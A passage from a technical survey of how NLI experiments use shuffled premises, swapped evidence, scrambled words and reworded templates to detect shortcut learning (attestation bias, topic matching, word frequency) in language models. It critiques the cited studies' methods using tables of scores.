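In this task, random premises are supposed never to entail their hypotheses, but McKenna and colleagues checked by hand and found that 9.6% did and another 3.8% were unclear.

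A perfect model would therefore answer "entailment" to between 9.6% and 13.4% of the questions, depending on how many of the undecided cases are entailments. It would score between 86.6% and 90.4% against the all-"false" answer key, and a model that scored 100% would have rejected real entailments.

This changes the reading of GPT-3.5's results. Suppose that 9.6% of the random premises in each group were real entailments, that GPT-3.5 accepted all of them, and that none of the undecided cases were entailments. Its true false-positive rate for attested hypotheses would be

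(41.3 − 9.6) / (100 − 9.6) = 35%.

For the unattested hypotheses, it would be (18.8 − 9.6) / 90.4, or 10%. About half of the apparent errors on these hypotheses would have been right answers, and the ratio between the groups would rise from 2.2 to about 3.4.

But attested hypotheses may have received more accidental entailments than the rest, because general hypotheses are more likely than specific ones both to be entailed by accident and to be true. That would explain part of the gap, and auditing the two groups separately would show how much.

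Accidental entailments can also affect scores against the original labels. If random premises entail 14% of the hypotheses originally labelled "true" and 5.2% of those labelled "false", the average is still 9.6%. But a perfect model would score 54.4%, and an experimenter might wrongly attribute the 4.4 points above chance to a cue in the hypotheses.

### How memory affects the scores

McKenna and colleagues also changed the names but kept the predicates. This makes the hypothesis unfamiliar without affecting the entailment, so a model that judges only the relation should give the same answers. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. Recall with common names also fell for LLaMA, from 68.4% to 53.7%, and for PaLM, from 76.2% to 52.4%. Precision changed much less.

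Familiar names did more harm than obscure ones. McKenna and colleagues suggest that models use names to look up stored facts, and that the more a person appears in a model's training data, the more likely the model is to rely on those facts instead of the premise.

To measure the effect on overall performance, they divided the original questions by whether the entailment label agreed with the model's classification of the hypothesis as true or false. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and models classify the hypothesis as true, so the two agree. "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", but the hypothesis is still true, so they disagree. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that random answers get 0% and perfect ones 100%. In the last two columns, placeholders such as "location X" replace the names.

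| Model | Label agrees with belief | Label disagrees | Agrees, names hidden | Disagrees, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 65.5% | 8.1% | 52.1% | 34.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0% | 10.8% | 67.1% | 18.8% |
| PaLM | 79.1% | 31.5% | 58.1% | 46.6% |

On the original questions, a model's belief about the hypothesis matches the label about as often as it doesn't. For GPT-3.5, it matched on 947 questions and didn't match on 837. The average score on a balanced test can therefore hide an excellent score on one of these groups and a near-random score on the other.

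The researchers used each model's own answers to define the groups, so a quirk in how the model responds to prompts could have affected both measurements. When they repeated the comparison using a majority vote of the three models to decide which hypotheses were attested, the gap grew slightly for LLaMA, from 57 to 59 points, and for PaLM, from 48 to 52, but shrank for GPT-3.5, from 74 to 47.

Hiding the names reduced the gap for every model without closing it. It also made another bias, towards hypotheses with common predicates, more pronounced.

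### Attestation bias after fine-tuning

Cheng and colleagues used the random premise task to test whether fine-tuning could reduce the bias. Because their 11,000 training pairs contained random names, the model's stored facts could not help it predict the labels. They trained the low-rank adapters with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a dropout rate of 0.05, which randomly switches off 5% of the adapter's inputs at each training step.

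They defined attestation bias as a difference between two rates:

AttBias = P("entailed" | hypothesis attested) − P("entailed" | hypothesis not attested).

By this measure, GPT-3.5's bias in the earlier experiment was 41.3 − 18.8 = 22.5 points. Cheng and colleagues compared their tuned models with the original models, which they ran both with and without chain-of-thought examples. Each example analysed the premise, the hypothesis and the relation between them before giving an answer. The table shows the bias on random premises, in percentage points.

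| Model | Original | With chain-of-thought examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 26.04 | 15.10 | 7.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.98 | 22.64 | 13.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 23.12 | 13.94 | 5.99 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 19.20 | 15.96 | 8.34 |

Fine-tuning reduced the bias by more than half in every model, but the largest, LLaMA-3-70B, needed more data. With 2,000 training pairs, its bias fell only from 19.20 to 18.63, while LLaMA-3-8B's fell from 23.12 to 14.03. With 18,000 pairs, the bias fell to 5.81 for LLaMA-3-70B and 4.87 for LLaMA-3-8B.

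A model can have a low bias and still make many errors. One that answers "entailed" to 45% of attested hypotheses and 40% of the others has a bias of 5 points. One that answers "entailed" to 20% and 5% has a bias of 15 points but makes far fewer errors. A model that always answers "entailed" has a bias of zero. After fine-tuning, all four models still answered "entailed" to at least 39.6% of the attested hypotheses with random premises, when a perfect model would do so for roughly a tenth. However, Cheng and colleagues computed the bias with accuracy fixed at 50%, so these rates may not match the models' normal answers.

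Chain-of-thought examples lowered LLaMA-3-8B's bias by nine points, but its score on the intact Levy/Holt questions also fell, from 66.87% to 62.40%. The other three models' scores on the intact questions fell by between one and five points. Fine-tuning lowered the bias without lowering any of these scores.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the reduction to training on false but logically sound examples. Two other features of the training may have contributed. First, they made their negative training pairs by replacing predicates, as the random premise task does, so the tuned models had already seen 5,500 items much like the test items, all with the answer "false". Second, random names might reduce the bias whether or not the relations are true, because they teach a model that its stored facts don't predict the label. The researchers could have checked the second possibility by measuring the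 bias of the control models they trained on shuffled relations, but they reported only those models' scores on intact questions.

### The same relations with different names

The tests with replaced names give better evidence that the tuned models learned something useful, because they keep both kinds of label. Cheng and colleagues replaced the names in Levy/Holt with either rare or common names of the same type. SNLI has few names, so they used ChatGPT to replace the words for ordinary things instead, such as changing "apple" to "book" in both sentences. They checked 50 items from each dataset by hand and found that the original labels still applied. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, in per cent.

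| Model | Rare names: original | tuned | Common names: original | tuned | SNLI: original | tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 66.17 | 67.37 | 61.04 | 68.92 | 76.13 | 77.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.27 | 71.20 | 59.96 | 72.27 | 78.17 | 80.43 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 61.80 | 71.27 | 59.05 | 70.96 | 78.31 | 80.03 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 71.99 | 76.14 | 69.55 | 76.71 | 80.26 | 83.29 |

Every model improved on every test, and the improvements were largest with common names. The most striking case was LLaMA-3-70B, which seemed to gain nothing from fine-tuning when tested with the dataset's original names but gained seven points with common replacement names. The model had probably been recalling some answers from memory before fine-tuning, and the tuned model reached the same score on the original names while relying less on memory.

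The original models also did worse with common names than with rare ones, as McKenna and colleagues had found. After fine-tuning, the difference almost disappeared or slightly reversed.

These tests still favour the tuned models in one respect. The tuned models had trained on thousands of odd statements about random people and places, while the original models had seen only four ordinary examples, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to such statements. A control model trained on the same names with shuffled relations would have had the same practice, but its score would also reflect any damage from the shuffled training.

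### Shuffled pairings

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) used a test-time shuffle to study whether a model's explanations contain the information behind its conclusions. In their simplest experiments, a small model produced a short explanation followed by one of eight possible claims. A classifier, the "consistency head", averaged the model's hidden states over the explanation and predicted the claim. They trained some models with a consistency loss, an extra penalty for hidden states from which the classifier could not predict the correct claim, and others without it.

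The researchers paired each explanation with a random claim at test time. They reasoned that a classifier that had memorised surface templates would still score well on the shuffled pairs, while one that used the explanation's content would fall to chance (one in eight, or 12.5%). The table shows the classifier's accuracy in three experiments. The models trained with the consistency loss are the ones whose classifier used only the explanation.

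| Experiment | Consistency loss | True pairs | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | no | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| Small | yes | 100% | 10.2% |
| Larger | no | 8.8% | 16.4% |
| Larger | yes | 100% | 12.9% |
| Overlapping wording | no | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Overlapping wording | yes | 100% | 10.2% |

A classifier that is always right on true pairs and one that has learned nothing useful can both score near chance on shuffled pairs, so that result can't show what either has learned. Ananthula and Kumarappan concluded from the fall to chance that the classifier reads the explanation's content. But the classifiers trained without the consistency loss were also near chance on shuffled pairs, and they could not predict the claim even from true pairs.

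A classifier that had memorised templates would also fall to chance. It would predict the claim that went with the template in training, but the answer key would now contain a random claim, so the two would match one time in eight. The first scoring rule has this weakness too, and the calculation is the same as when an experimenter permutes the test labels.

This is especially clear in the larger experiment, where seven of the eight shuffled scores are exactly 12.89%, or 33 of 256 shuffled pairs. Four of the seven are for claims the models generated and three are for the classifiers. The outputs behind these scores were all perfect or nearly perfect on true pairs, so they agreed with one another and matched the same 33 random claims. The score depends on that particular shuffle, and any perfect model would have received the same one.

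The contrast between 100% and 4.7% on true pairs is much better evidence that the consistency loss worked, and so is a different test. The researchers swapped in an explanation for another claim and checked whether the prediction changed to match. With overlapping wording, it did so every time with the consistency loss and 6.25% of the time without it. The classifier might still be responding to a template, as Ananthula and Kumarappan point out.

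### Swapping the evidence

A swap is more informative than a random pairing because the experimenter can predict which answer the model would give under each explanation of its behaviour. Ananthula and Kumarappan applied the idea to FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose task closely resembles entailment. Each item pairs a claim with evidence that supports it, refutes it, or doesn't contain enough information to do either. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 50,000 items and compared classifiers that averaged its hidden states over different parts of the text.

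A classifier that used only the claim's hidden states was about 84% accurate, while one that used only the evidence's was about 44% accurate. The researchers then kept each claim and swapped the evidence. The evidence-based classifier gave the new evidence's label 46% of the time and the original label 23% of the time. The claim-based classifier, though more accurate, was less sensitive to the evidence and gave the new label only 34% of the time, about what guessing among three labels would produce.

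Ananthula and Kumarappan interpret the evidence-based result as genuine sensitivity to evidence. That is true in a narrow sense, but the result doesn't show that the classifier compared the evidence with the claim. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and the evidence comes first in the order the paper describes, so the hidden states over the evidence would contain nothing about the claim. The classifier could only have learned which label usually goes with that kind of evidence, a cue in the premise alone. This would also explain why it followed the new evidence about as often as it had been right with the original evidence.

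The researchers trained a second model from scratch. A classifier that used the whole sequence was 99.0% accurate and followed the swapped evidence 98.2% of the time. The researchers suggest that such a model learns the association between claims and labels almost perfectly. But that association can't explain why the predictions changed, because the claims stayed the same in this test. Either the classifier used the evidence, or something else in the sequence revealed the new label. The sequence ends with a label token, so it would be worth checking whether the classifier's average over the sequence included that token.

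Each swapped pair also needs a correct new label. If a claim about Paris is paired with evidence that refuted a claim about lions, the right answer is "not enough information". Scoring the model against the evidence's old label would count that answer as a failure.

For entailment, the experimenter can avoid these problems by using each hypothesis twice, once with a premise that entails it and once with one that doesn't. For example, "Ben drove to Oslo" entails "Ben went to Oslo", but "Ben wrote to Oslo" doesn't. The experimenter labels both pairs by hand and gives credit only when the model gets both right. A model that ignores the premise gives the same answer twice and scores zero, whether it always answers "false", uses the "went to" rule or relies on what it learned about Ben in training. Random guessing scores 25%. Each premise should also appear equally often with each label, so that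 the premise alone doesn't predict the answer.

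## Shortcuts that also fall to chance when relations are shuffled

Pairing a hypothesis with a random premise removes the entailment between them and usually every other connection too, including their shared topic. If a model's score then falls to chance, the model was using some connection between premise and hypothesis, but not necessarily entailment.

### Four invented learners

Suppose a test has 200 items. In 100 of them, the premise entails the hypothesis. In another 90, the predicates are unrelated, as in "John shopped in IKEA" and "John fell ill in IKEA". The last ten are entailments in the wrong order, such as "John went to IKEA" followed by "John shopped in IKEA". Real tests can have a similar mix. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* classifies 9,198 of the 10,090 non-entailing items (91%) in the Levy/Holt test split as having unrelated predicates.

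Four learners take the test. The first always answers "entailed". The second reads only the hypothesis and answers "entailed" if its predicate is general, like "went to", as it is in 70 of the entailing items and 30 of the others. The third, the topical learner, answers "entailed" whenever the two predicates concern the same topic. The fourth judges entailment correctly.

They then take two more tests. In the first, the experimenter gives every item a random premise predicate from an unrelated topic. The second is a directional test, with 100 one-way entailments and the same 100 pairs reversed. The hypothesis has a general predicate in 80 of the entailing pairs and 20 of the reversed pairs.

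| Learner | Original test | Random premises, original labels | Random premises, correct labels | Directional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "entailed" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reads only the hypothesis | 70% | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Topical | 95% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Computes entailment | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Only the directional test clearly separates the topical learner from the entailment learner. The two give identical answers to every item with a random premise, so no scoring rule can distinguish them on those items, and their scores differ by only five points on the original test. On the full Levy/Holt test split, a perfect topical learner would score 93%, missing only the 892 reversed entailments.

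Shuffling the training data doesn't rule out topic matching either. A model that learned to match topics from true pairs would score 95% on the original test, while its control model, trained on pairs with no shared topics, could easily score 50%. The gap would look like evidence that the first model had learned entailment.

The directional test is weak against the learner that reads only the hypothesis, which does better on it than on the original test because one-way entailments tend to run from specific predicates to general ones. A test that uses random premises but keeps the original labels exposes this learner, so an experimenter needs both the directional test and the random-premise test.

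### Lexical memorisation

Researchers encountered one-sided learners well before they fine-tuned large language models on entailment, when they were training classifiers to recognise hypernyms. A hypernym is a word for a broader category, as "animal" is for "cat". In 2015, Levy and colleagues found that these classifiers accepted pairs such as (banana, animal) because "animal" is usually a category, a mistake called lexical memorisation.

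The usual precaution is a lexical split, which divides the vocabulary between training and test data. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, used one and saw the F1 score of the best classifier based on word vectors fall from 0.746 to 0.637. The smaller training set may explain part of that fall, since the split cut it from 49,475 pairs to 20,335. The F1 score of their own system, which also used sentences containing both words, fell from 0.901 to 0.700, which they attributed to overly general sentence patterns rather than memorisation. They also defended using information about one word alone, arguing that in most applications the system will already have seen at least one of the two words, and that how often that word has been a hypernym is useful evidence.

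A lexical split can also miss the problem. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, found that their classifiers did nearly as well with a lexical split as without one. They discarded only about 30% of the pairs, fewer than Levy and colleagues did, so they had more training data. They suggest that a classifier can recognise an unfamiliar hypernym such as "appliance" by its similarity to one in the training data, such as "device".

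They then added 139 switched pairs, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon), to a test that mixed true hypernym pairs with random ones. The best classifier wrongly accepted 121 of them as hypernym pairs, and its average precision over the 100 highest-ranked pairs fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The average precision of an untrained measure, based on how similar the two words' contexts were and how much one word's contexts included the other's, rose from 0.818 to 0.882.

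Switched pairs therefore expose lexical memorisation even when a lexical split doesn't. But rifles and animals have little in common, so a learner that only measured similarity would also reject that pair. Passing a switched-pair test shows that a system compares the two words, but not that it can tell which one is the category.

### Hypothesis-only baselines

The equivalent check for sentences is a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier trained on the hypotheses and labels without the premises. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained one that scored 67% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources. Guessing among the three labels would give 33.3%. Poliak and colleagues found similar cues in the hypotheses of several other datasets that year.

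Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, repeated the test with RoBERTa, a stronger model, and got 71.9% on SNLI and 90.1% on MNLI. The MNLI figure is hard to believe because RoBERTa scores about 90.6% on that dataset with both sentences, which would mean the premises add almost nothing. Until someone reproduces it, the 2018 figure is safer to cite.

Directional data can contain especially many such cues. Li and colleagues replaced every premise with the word "true" and fine-tuned a smaller RoBERTa on the directional part of Levy/Holt. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 100, this hypothesis-only model reached 48.9, compared with 82.9 for a model that saw both sentences. They warn against subtracting one score from the other to measure how much the model learned about entailment, because the scores are not additive.

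Newer models seem less prone to this shortcut when they haven't been fine-tuned on the dataset. For *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote entailment questions about sentences from mathematics papers. When they replaced the premise with a dummy, four large language models labelled essentially every hypothesis neutral, which is the right answer. But these models had no chance to learn which hypotheses went with which labels in that dataset. A fine-tuned model can learn this from thousands of labelled examples, so anyone who fine-tunes a model should still train a hypothesis-only copy on the same data.

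### Topic without direction

A real model can behave almost exactly like the invented topical learner. Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on three versions of Levy/Holt and tested each model on all three. The symmetric version contains only paraphrases and unrelated pairs, so direction doesn't matter for any of its items. The scores use the same scale as before.

| Trained on | Tested on directional items | Tested on symmetric items | Tested on all items |
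|---|---|---|---|
| Directional items | 82.9 | 9.9 | 24.7 |
| Symmetric items | 0.2 | 79.1 | 61.3 |
| All items | 46.4 | 84.8 | 77.7 |

The model trained on symmetric items scored 79.1 on new items of the same kind and 0.2 on directional ones. Matching topics worked on its training data, so the low score doesn't show that RoBERTa can't learn direction. The model trained on all items had directional examples in its training data and scored 46.4 on the directional test. The hypothesis-only model scored slightly higher, at 48.9, so the 46.4 is weak evidence that the model trained on all items compared the sentences in the right order.

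In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained the model to tell paraphrases from one-way entailments, and showed it every pair in both orders at once so that it couldn't use direction. This lowered the score only from 26.9 to 19.8 for pairs in the entailing order, and from 45.8 to 35.6 for pairs in the reverse order. The model had apparently been relying mostly on how similar the predicates were.

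Some tests of word pairs don't measure whether a model knows the direction of the relation. *HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes between deciding whether one of two words is a category that includes the other, deciding which word is the category, and doing both. A model that has learned only whether words share a topic can do well at the first task if the pairs without that relation are also unrelated in topic, but it has to guess at the second.

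The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk* (2024) reports how eight language models judged the verb pairs in *HyperLex*. With the prompts the paper calls "reverse", Vicuna accepted every pair and Mistral rejected every pair, so each scored 50%. The best model scored 68.9%. Always giving the same answer is a different shortcut from matching topics, but both score at chance on a balanced test of direction.

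Larger models did better on the mathematics questions. In these questions, a neutral hypothesis is about the same subject as its premise but doesn't follow from it, so a model that relied only on topic would call every neutral pair entailed. GPT-4 called 10.8% of them entailed, and Claude 3 called 6.5% entailed. de Paiva and colleagues also found that models judged 49 of 495 contradictions differently when the two sentences changed places, although a contradiction holds in both directions.

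*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) looks for the direction of word relations in models' internal representations. The highest score for any relation was only 0.18, for hypernyms in LLaMA. Synonyms, which have no direction, scored at most 0.04. A model may judge direction well in a sentence even if its representations of single words barely encode it.

### Frequency

A learner can still use the earlier rule on a directional test, answering "true" whenever the hypothesis has the more common predicate. "Went to" is more common than "shopped in", so this learner gets the pair right in both orders. If 80 of the 100 one-way entailments in the invented test run from a rarer predicate to a more common one, this learner scores 80%.

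McKenna and colleagues described this bias in 2023. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to call a false entailment true when the premise predicate was the rarer one. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng and colleagues then looked for the source of the bias in the training data. They measured average verb frequency in the entailment graphs, reported earlier in rounded form, and in three other datasets, including RTE, an early set of entailment questions. The figures are word frequencies multiplied by 1,000.

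| Dataset | Entailed: premise | Entailed: hypothesis | Not entailed: premise | Not entailed: hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graphs | 36.05 | 209.1 | 109.35 | 32.84 |
| Levy/Holt | 9.97 | 24.29 | 8.38 | 6.53 |
| RTE | 60.89 | 62.24 | 73.01 | 60.09 |
| MNLI | 69.30 | 72.71 | 69.10 | 65.80 |

The pattern has the same direction in all four, but its size varies widely. In the entailing items of the entailment graphs, the hypothesis verbs are nearly six times as common as the premise verbs. The difference is about 5% in MNLI and 2% in RTE, probably too little for a frequency rule to be much use.

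To test whether models use the pattern, Cheng and colleagues split the directional Levy/Holt questions into two parts. Frequency predicts the right answer in the consistent part and the wrong one in the adversarial part. Reversing a pair changes both its label and its frequency order, so a pair and its reverse belong in the same part. A model that used only frequency would get every consistent item right and every adversarial item wrong. These are the areas under the curve, in per cent, before and after fine-tuning on entailment graphs.

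| Model | Consistent: original | tuned | Adversarial: original | tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.74 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 73.51 | 80.8 | 64.99 | 62.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.31 | 83.61 | 57.23 | 58.79 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.25 | 85.25 | 70.55 | 69.67 |

Every model did worse on the adversarial items than on the consistent ones, even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then raised scores on the consistent items by 1 to 18 points, while scores on the adversarial items moved by less than 3 points in either direction. Almost all the improvement therefore came on items that a frequency rule would answer correctly.

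Fine-tuning also changed which entailments LLaMA-3-8B missed. Before fine-tuning, the missed entailments had an average verb frequency of 26 in the premise and 34 in the hypothesis. Afterwards, these averages were 69 and 23, so the model was now mostly missing entailments from a common verb to a rarer one.

Cheng and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning increases reliance on frequency. That is the most natural reading, but a model that had only come to rely more on frequency should have scored lower on the adversarial items, and on average these models' scores hardly fell. They may have learned something else that made up for the loss. All the tuned models also stayed above 50% on the adversarial items, so none of them used frequency alone.

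A frequency rule could also have produced some of the gains in the earlier experiments with entailment graphs, where fine-tuned models improved on Levy/Holt questions with unfamiliar names. Changing the names does not change the predicates, so these gains are weaker evidence that the models learned about relations than they first seemed.

Training on the other datasets, RTE and MNLI, had a different effect. The two models tested scored within two points of their earlier results on consistent items and three to four points lower on adversarial ones. This widened the gap between the two parts without any benefit, even though the frequency differences in those datasets are small.

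#### Is it a mistake to use frequency?

McKenna and colleagues called the frequency pattern an artefact with "no direct relationship with meaning". Cheng and colleagues see more of a connection. Specific statements tend to entail general ones, and the team found that general verbs were also more frequent on average. They collected pairs of verbs from WordNet, a database of word relations, in which one verb is a more general term for the other. The general verbs had an average frequency of 12.18 and the specific ones 4.13.

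In the hypotheses of Levy/Holt's entailing items, they counted 92 general verbs and 65 specific ones from such pairs. In the hypotheses of the other items, they counted 56 general verbs and 101 specific ones. A model that learns to prefer common hypotheses is therefore picking up real but indirect evidence about entailment, which someone who had to guess would be sensible to use.

Relying on word frequency becomes a mistake when it overrides the meanings of the words. "Ana killed Ben" entails "Ana harmed Ben", but "killed" is the more common verb, so a model that relies on frequency rejects this entailment and accepts its reverse. Reporting scores on consistent and adversarial items separately, as Cheng and colleagues did, exposes the mistake. An average over both would have shown only that fine-tuning helped.

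Shuffling the premises gives less clear results. A very common hypothesis predicate will usually be more common than the random predicate that replaces the original premise, so a model that learned to compare predicate frequencies would keep part of its score against the original labels. An experimenter might mistakenly attribute that remaining score to an ordinary cue in the hypothesis.

### Shuffling words instead of relations

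Another well-known control scrambles the words within each sentence but keeps the sentence pairs intact. Its effect is almost the opposite of a relation shuffle's. It preserves the topic, the shared words and the frequencies, but removes the grammar that shows who did what to whom. The hypothetical topical learner would still score 95% on the original test if the words in each sentence were scrambled.

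In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) trained models on normal MNLI sentences and tested them on scrambled ones. They made 100 scrambled versions of each test item, with no word left in its original position. RoBERTa labelled at least one version correctly for 98.7% of the items. This is their best-known figure, but a model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts.

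They also found that RoBERTa gave the same answer to 70.7% of the scrambled versions of items it had originally answered correctly. Including the items it had originally got wrong, this works out to roughly 67% accuracy on scrambled text, compared with 90.6% on normal text. Word order mattered, but the model's accuracy stayed far above the 33% expected from guessing, and it was usually confident in its answers.

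Sinha and colleagues also gave 200 scrambled pairs to two experts, who labelled 58% and 38% of them correctly. The researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so the comparison shows that the pairs were hard for people but doesn't measure how much better the model was.

When RoBERTa was fine-tuned to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled sentences while still learning from normal ones, the share of MNLI items with at least one correctly labelled scrambled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. A model would get about the same share by giving every scrambled pair the same label. Accuracy on normal sentences stayed at about 90%, so a model doesn't need to ignore word order to do well on MNLI.

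#### Word overlap

Kavumba and colleagues showed that a model might instead be using the word overlap between premise and hypothesis. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with a prompt template on 16 MNLI examples per label, then tested it on HANS, a dataset in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise whether or not the premise entails it. For example, "The doctor advised the president" follows from "The president was advised by the doctor" but not from "The president advised the doctor".

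The model was right on 98.7% of the entailing items and 7.4% of the others, because it answered "entailed" almost every time. After the researchers scrambled the words, which left the overlap between the sentences unchanged, it was still right on about 91% of the entailing items and 9% of the others.

A learner that uses word overlap would look much better after re-pairing, because most of the shared words disappear. Swapping the two arguments is the most direct control for exposing it, because "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president" contain exactly the same words.

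#### Newer models and scrambled text

More recent language models also keep many of their answers when words are scrambled, but perhaps for a different reason. In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024), scrambling the words in the facts a model needed to answer a question had little effect on its performance. The paper notes that large models may be able to restore the original order internally before they answer. *Unnatural Error Correction: GPT-4 Can Almost Perfectly Handle Unnatural Scrambled Text* (2023) reports such an ability in its title.

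If a model can reconstruct a scrambled sentence, as a person can with "IKEA shopped John in", it is correct to give the same answer. Scrambling is therefore a poor way to test a strong model for shortcuts. Exchanging the arguments is better because both sentences remain grammatical and there is nothing to repair. The effect of scrambling also depends on the task. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) cites earlier work in which models were more sensitive to scrambling on RTE than on several other language tasks.

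### Building a better directional test

A directional test that includes every pair in both orders already exposes a topical learner, which scores zero if it gets credit only when both answers are right. The test doesn't remove the cue in the hypothesis, because the hypothesis always contains the general predicate in the true item and the specific predicate in the false item.

The earlier solution of using each hypothesis twice also works here, with chains of three predicates and the middle one as the hypothesis. For example, jogging to a shop entails running there, which entails going there. "Ran to" can therefore be the hypothesis of a true item whose premise is "jogged to" and of a false item whose premise is "went to".

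The experimenter should also include chains in which the entailed verb is not always the more common one. For example, assassinating someone entails killing them, which entails harming them, but "killed" is more common than both "assassinated" and "harmed".

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Topical learner | Frequency learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana jogged to the shop | Ana ran to the shop | true | true | true |
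| Ana went to the shop | Ana ran to the shop | false | true | false |
| Ana assassinated Ben | Ana killed Ben | true | true | true |
| Ana harmed Ben | Ana killed Ben | false | true | true |

The frequency learner gets the first chain entirely right but fails on the last item. Chains like these take a lot of work to collect, so an experimenter who wants thousands of items may have to accept some remaining cues.

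Training on one dataset and testing on another helps with such shortcuts, because the same cues may not apply in both. Li and colleagues built a test of this kind, called BoOQA, from news articles. A true statement might be "John goes to IKEA", and a false one "John drives to IKEA", if no article from the same three days supports it. They also matched the frequencies of the true and false statements. A hypothesis-only model still scored 51.0 when they trained it on the English part of BoOQA, but only 2.8 when they trained it on Levy/Holt.

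RoBERTa fine-tuned on all of Levy/Holt scored 25.6 on the English BoOQA questions. Training on symmetric items alone gave nearly the same score, 25.1. Training on directional items gave only 15.1, although that model had scored 82.9 on Levy/Holt's own directional questions.

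## Changing the wording while keeping the relations

A shuffled-relation control tests whether a model depends on the relation. The reverse control keeps the relation and the correct answer but changes the wording, to test whether the model depends on the phrasing it saw in training.

An experimenter can change the template, the wording of the premise or the structure of a sentence. In the IKEA example, a new template might be "John shopped in IKEA. Does it follow that John went to IKEA?" The premise might become "John did some shopping in IKEA" or, with a different structure, "It was IKEA that John shopped in". The answer is "true" in every version.

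The table shows how to interpret the two tests together. Here, shuffling means giving each hypothesis a random premise and scoring the answers against the original labels.

| | Score holds after rewording | Score falls after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| **Score falls after shuffling** | The model uses a connection between the sentences and finds it in new wording | The model uses a connection between the sentences, but only in the trained wording |
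| **Score holds after shuffling** | The model uses a cue that survives both changes, such as a general predicate in the hypothesis | The model uses a cue in the wording, such as a template that varies with the label |

A model in the top right cell might score 90% in the trained template, 50% after shuffling and 55% in a new template. It compares the sentences, but only when they appear between "If" and "then". Someone who saw only the shuffled score might conclude that the model had learned entailment, and someone who saw only the reworded score might conclude that it had memorised the template. A constant template can't predict the label, but a model may still need it to apply what it has learned.

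Accuracy can also fall after rewording for reasons other than reliance on the trained template. The new wording may change the correct answer. If "assassinated" becomes "attacked", the premise no longer entails that Ana died. The new template may also be harder for every model. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 62% to 80% in the trained template and from 55% to 72% in a new one. The tuned model scores eight points lower in the new template, but fine-tuning added 17 points there and 18 in the trained one, so nearly all of the gain carried over.

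### Misleading and superfluous instructions

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, an early test of template wording, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for the entailment task RTE. Some were sensible questions about whether the hypothesis followed from the premise. Others were questions about whether the premise was sports news, or had an irrelevant sentence about boiling bonito flakes between the premise and the hypothesis. The models learned from 4 to 256 examples.

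The models, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with sensible ones. Misleading templates gave mixed results. The models usually did much worse with templates that had no words besides the premise and hypothesis. The choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no", mattered more than the template's meaning.

In these experiments, each model answered in the template it had learned from. The results therefore show that a model can learn from a template that doesn't make sense, but not whether the learning transfers to another template. They also show why a rewording control needs real paraphrases. A model that judges entailment when given a question about sports news isn't following its instructions, so a steady score on such prompts is not a good result.

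In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) kept the instruction and added the phrase "without generating unrelated text", which should change nothing. They then replaced "unrelated" with synonyms and "text" with eight nouns prominent in FLAN, a collection of templates for training models to follow instructions. One version ended "without generating irrelevant hypotheses". They tested three models trained on FLAN, using MMLU and BBH, a set of 23 difficult tasks. The scores are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the synonyms.

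| Model | MMLU: standard | with "text" | with FLAN nouns | BBH: standard | with "text" | with FLAN nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 XL (3B) | 47.1 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 33.7 | 30.3 | 27.3 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL (11B) | 52.5 | 49.1 | 46.9 | 41.0 | 33.1 | 30.7 |
| FLAN-UL2 (20B) | 53.1 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 34.5 | 20.9 | 16.7 |

The largest model's score fell the most. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the models had overfitted to the FLAN templates, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. "Answers" is one of the prominent nouns, yet FLAN-UL2's MMLU score fell only 1.2 points for it, compared with 35.1 for "questions".

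That last figure leaves an accuracy of 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among MMLU's four options. The scoring program accepted only exact matches, so FLAN-UL2 was probably giving many replies in the wrong form. If so, the added words had the opposite effect of a format gain. They disrupted how the model answered, though it may still have known as much as before. Measuring the share of replies in the wrong form would show whether this happened.

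### Grammar as a template

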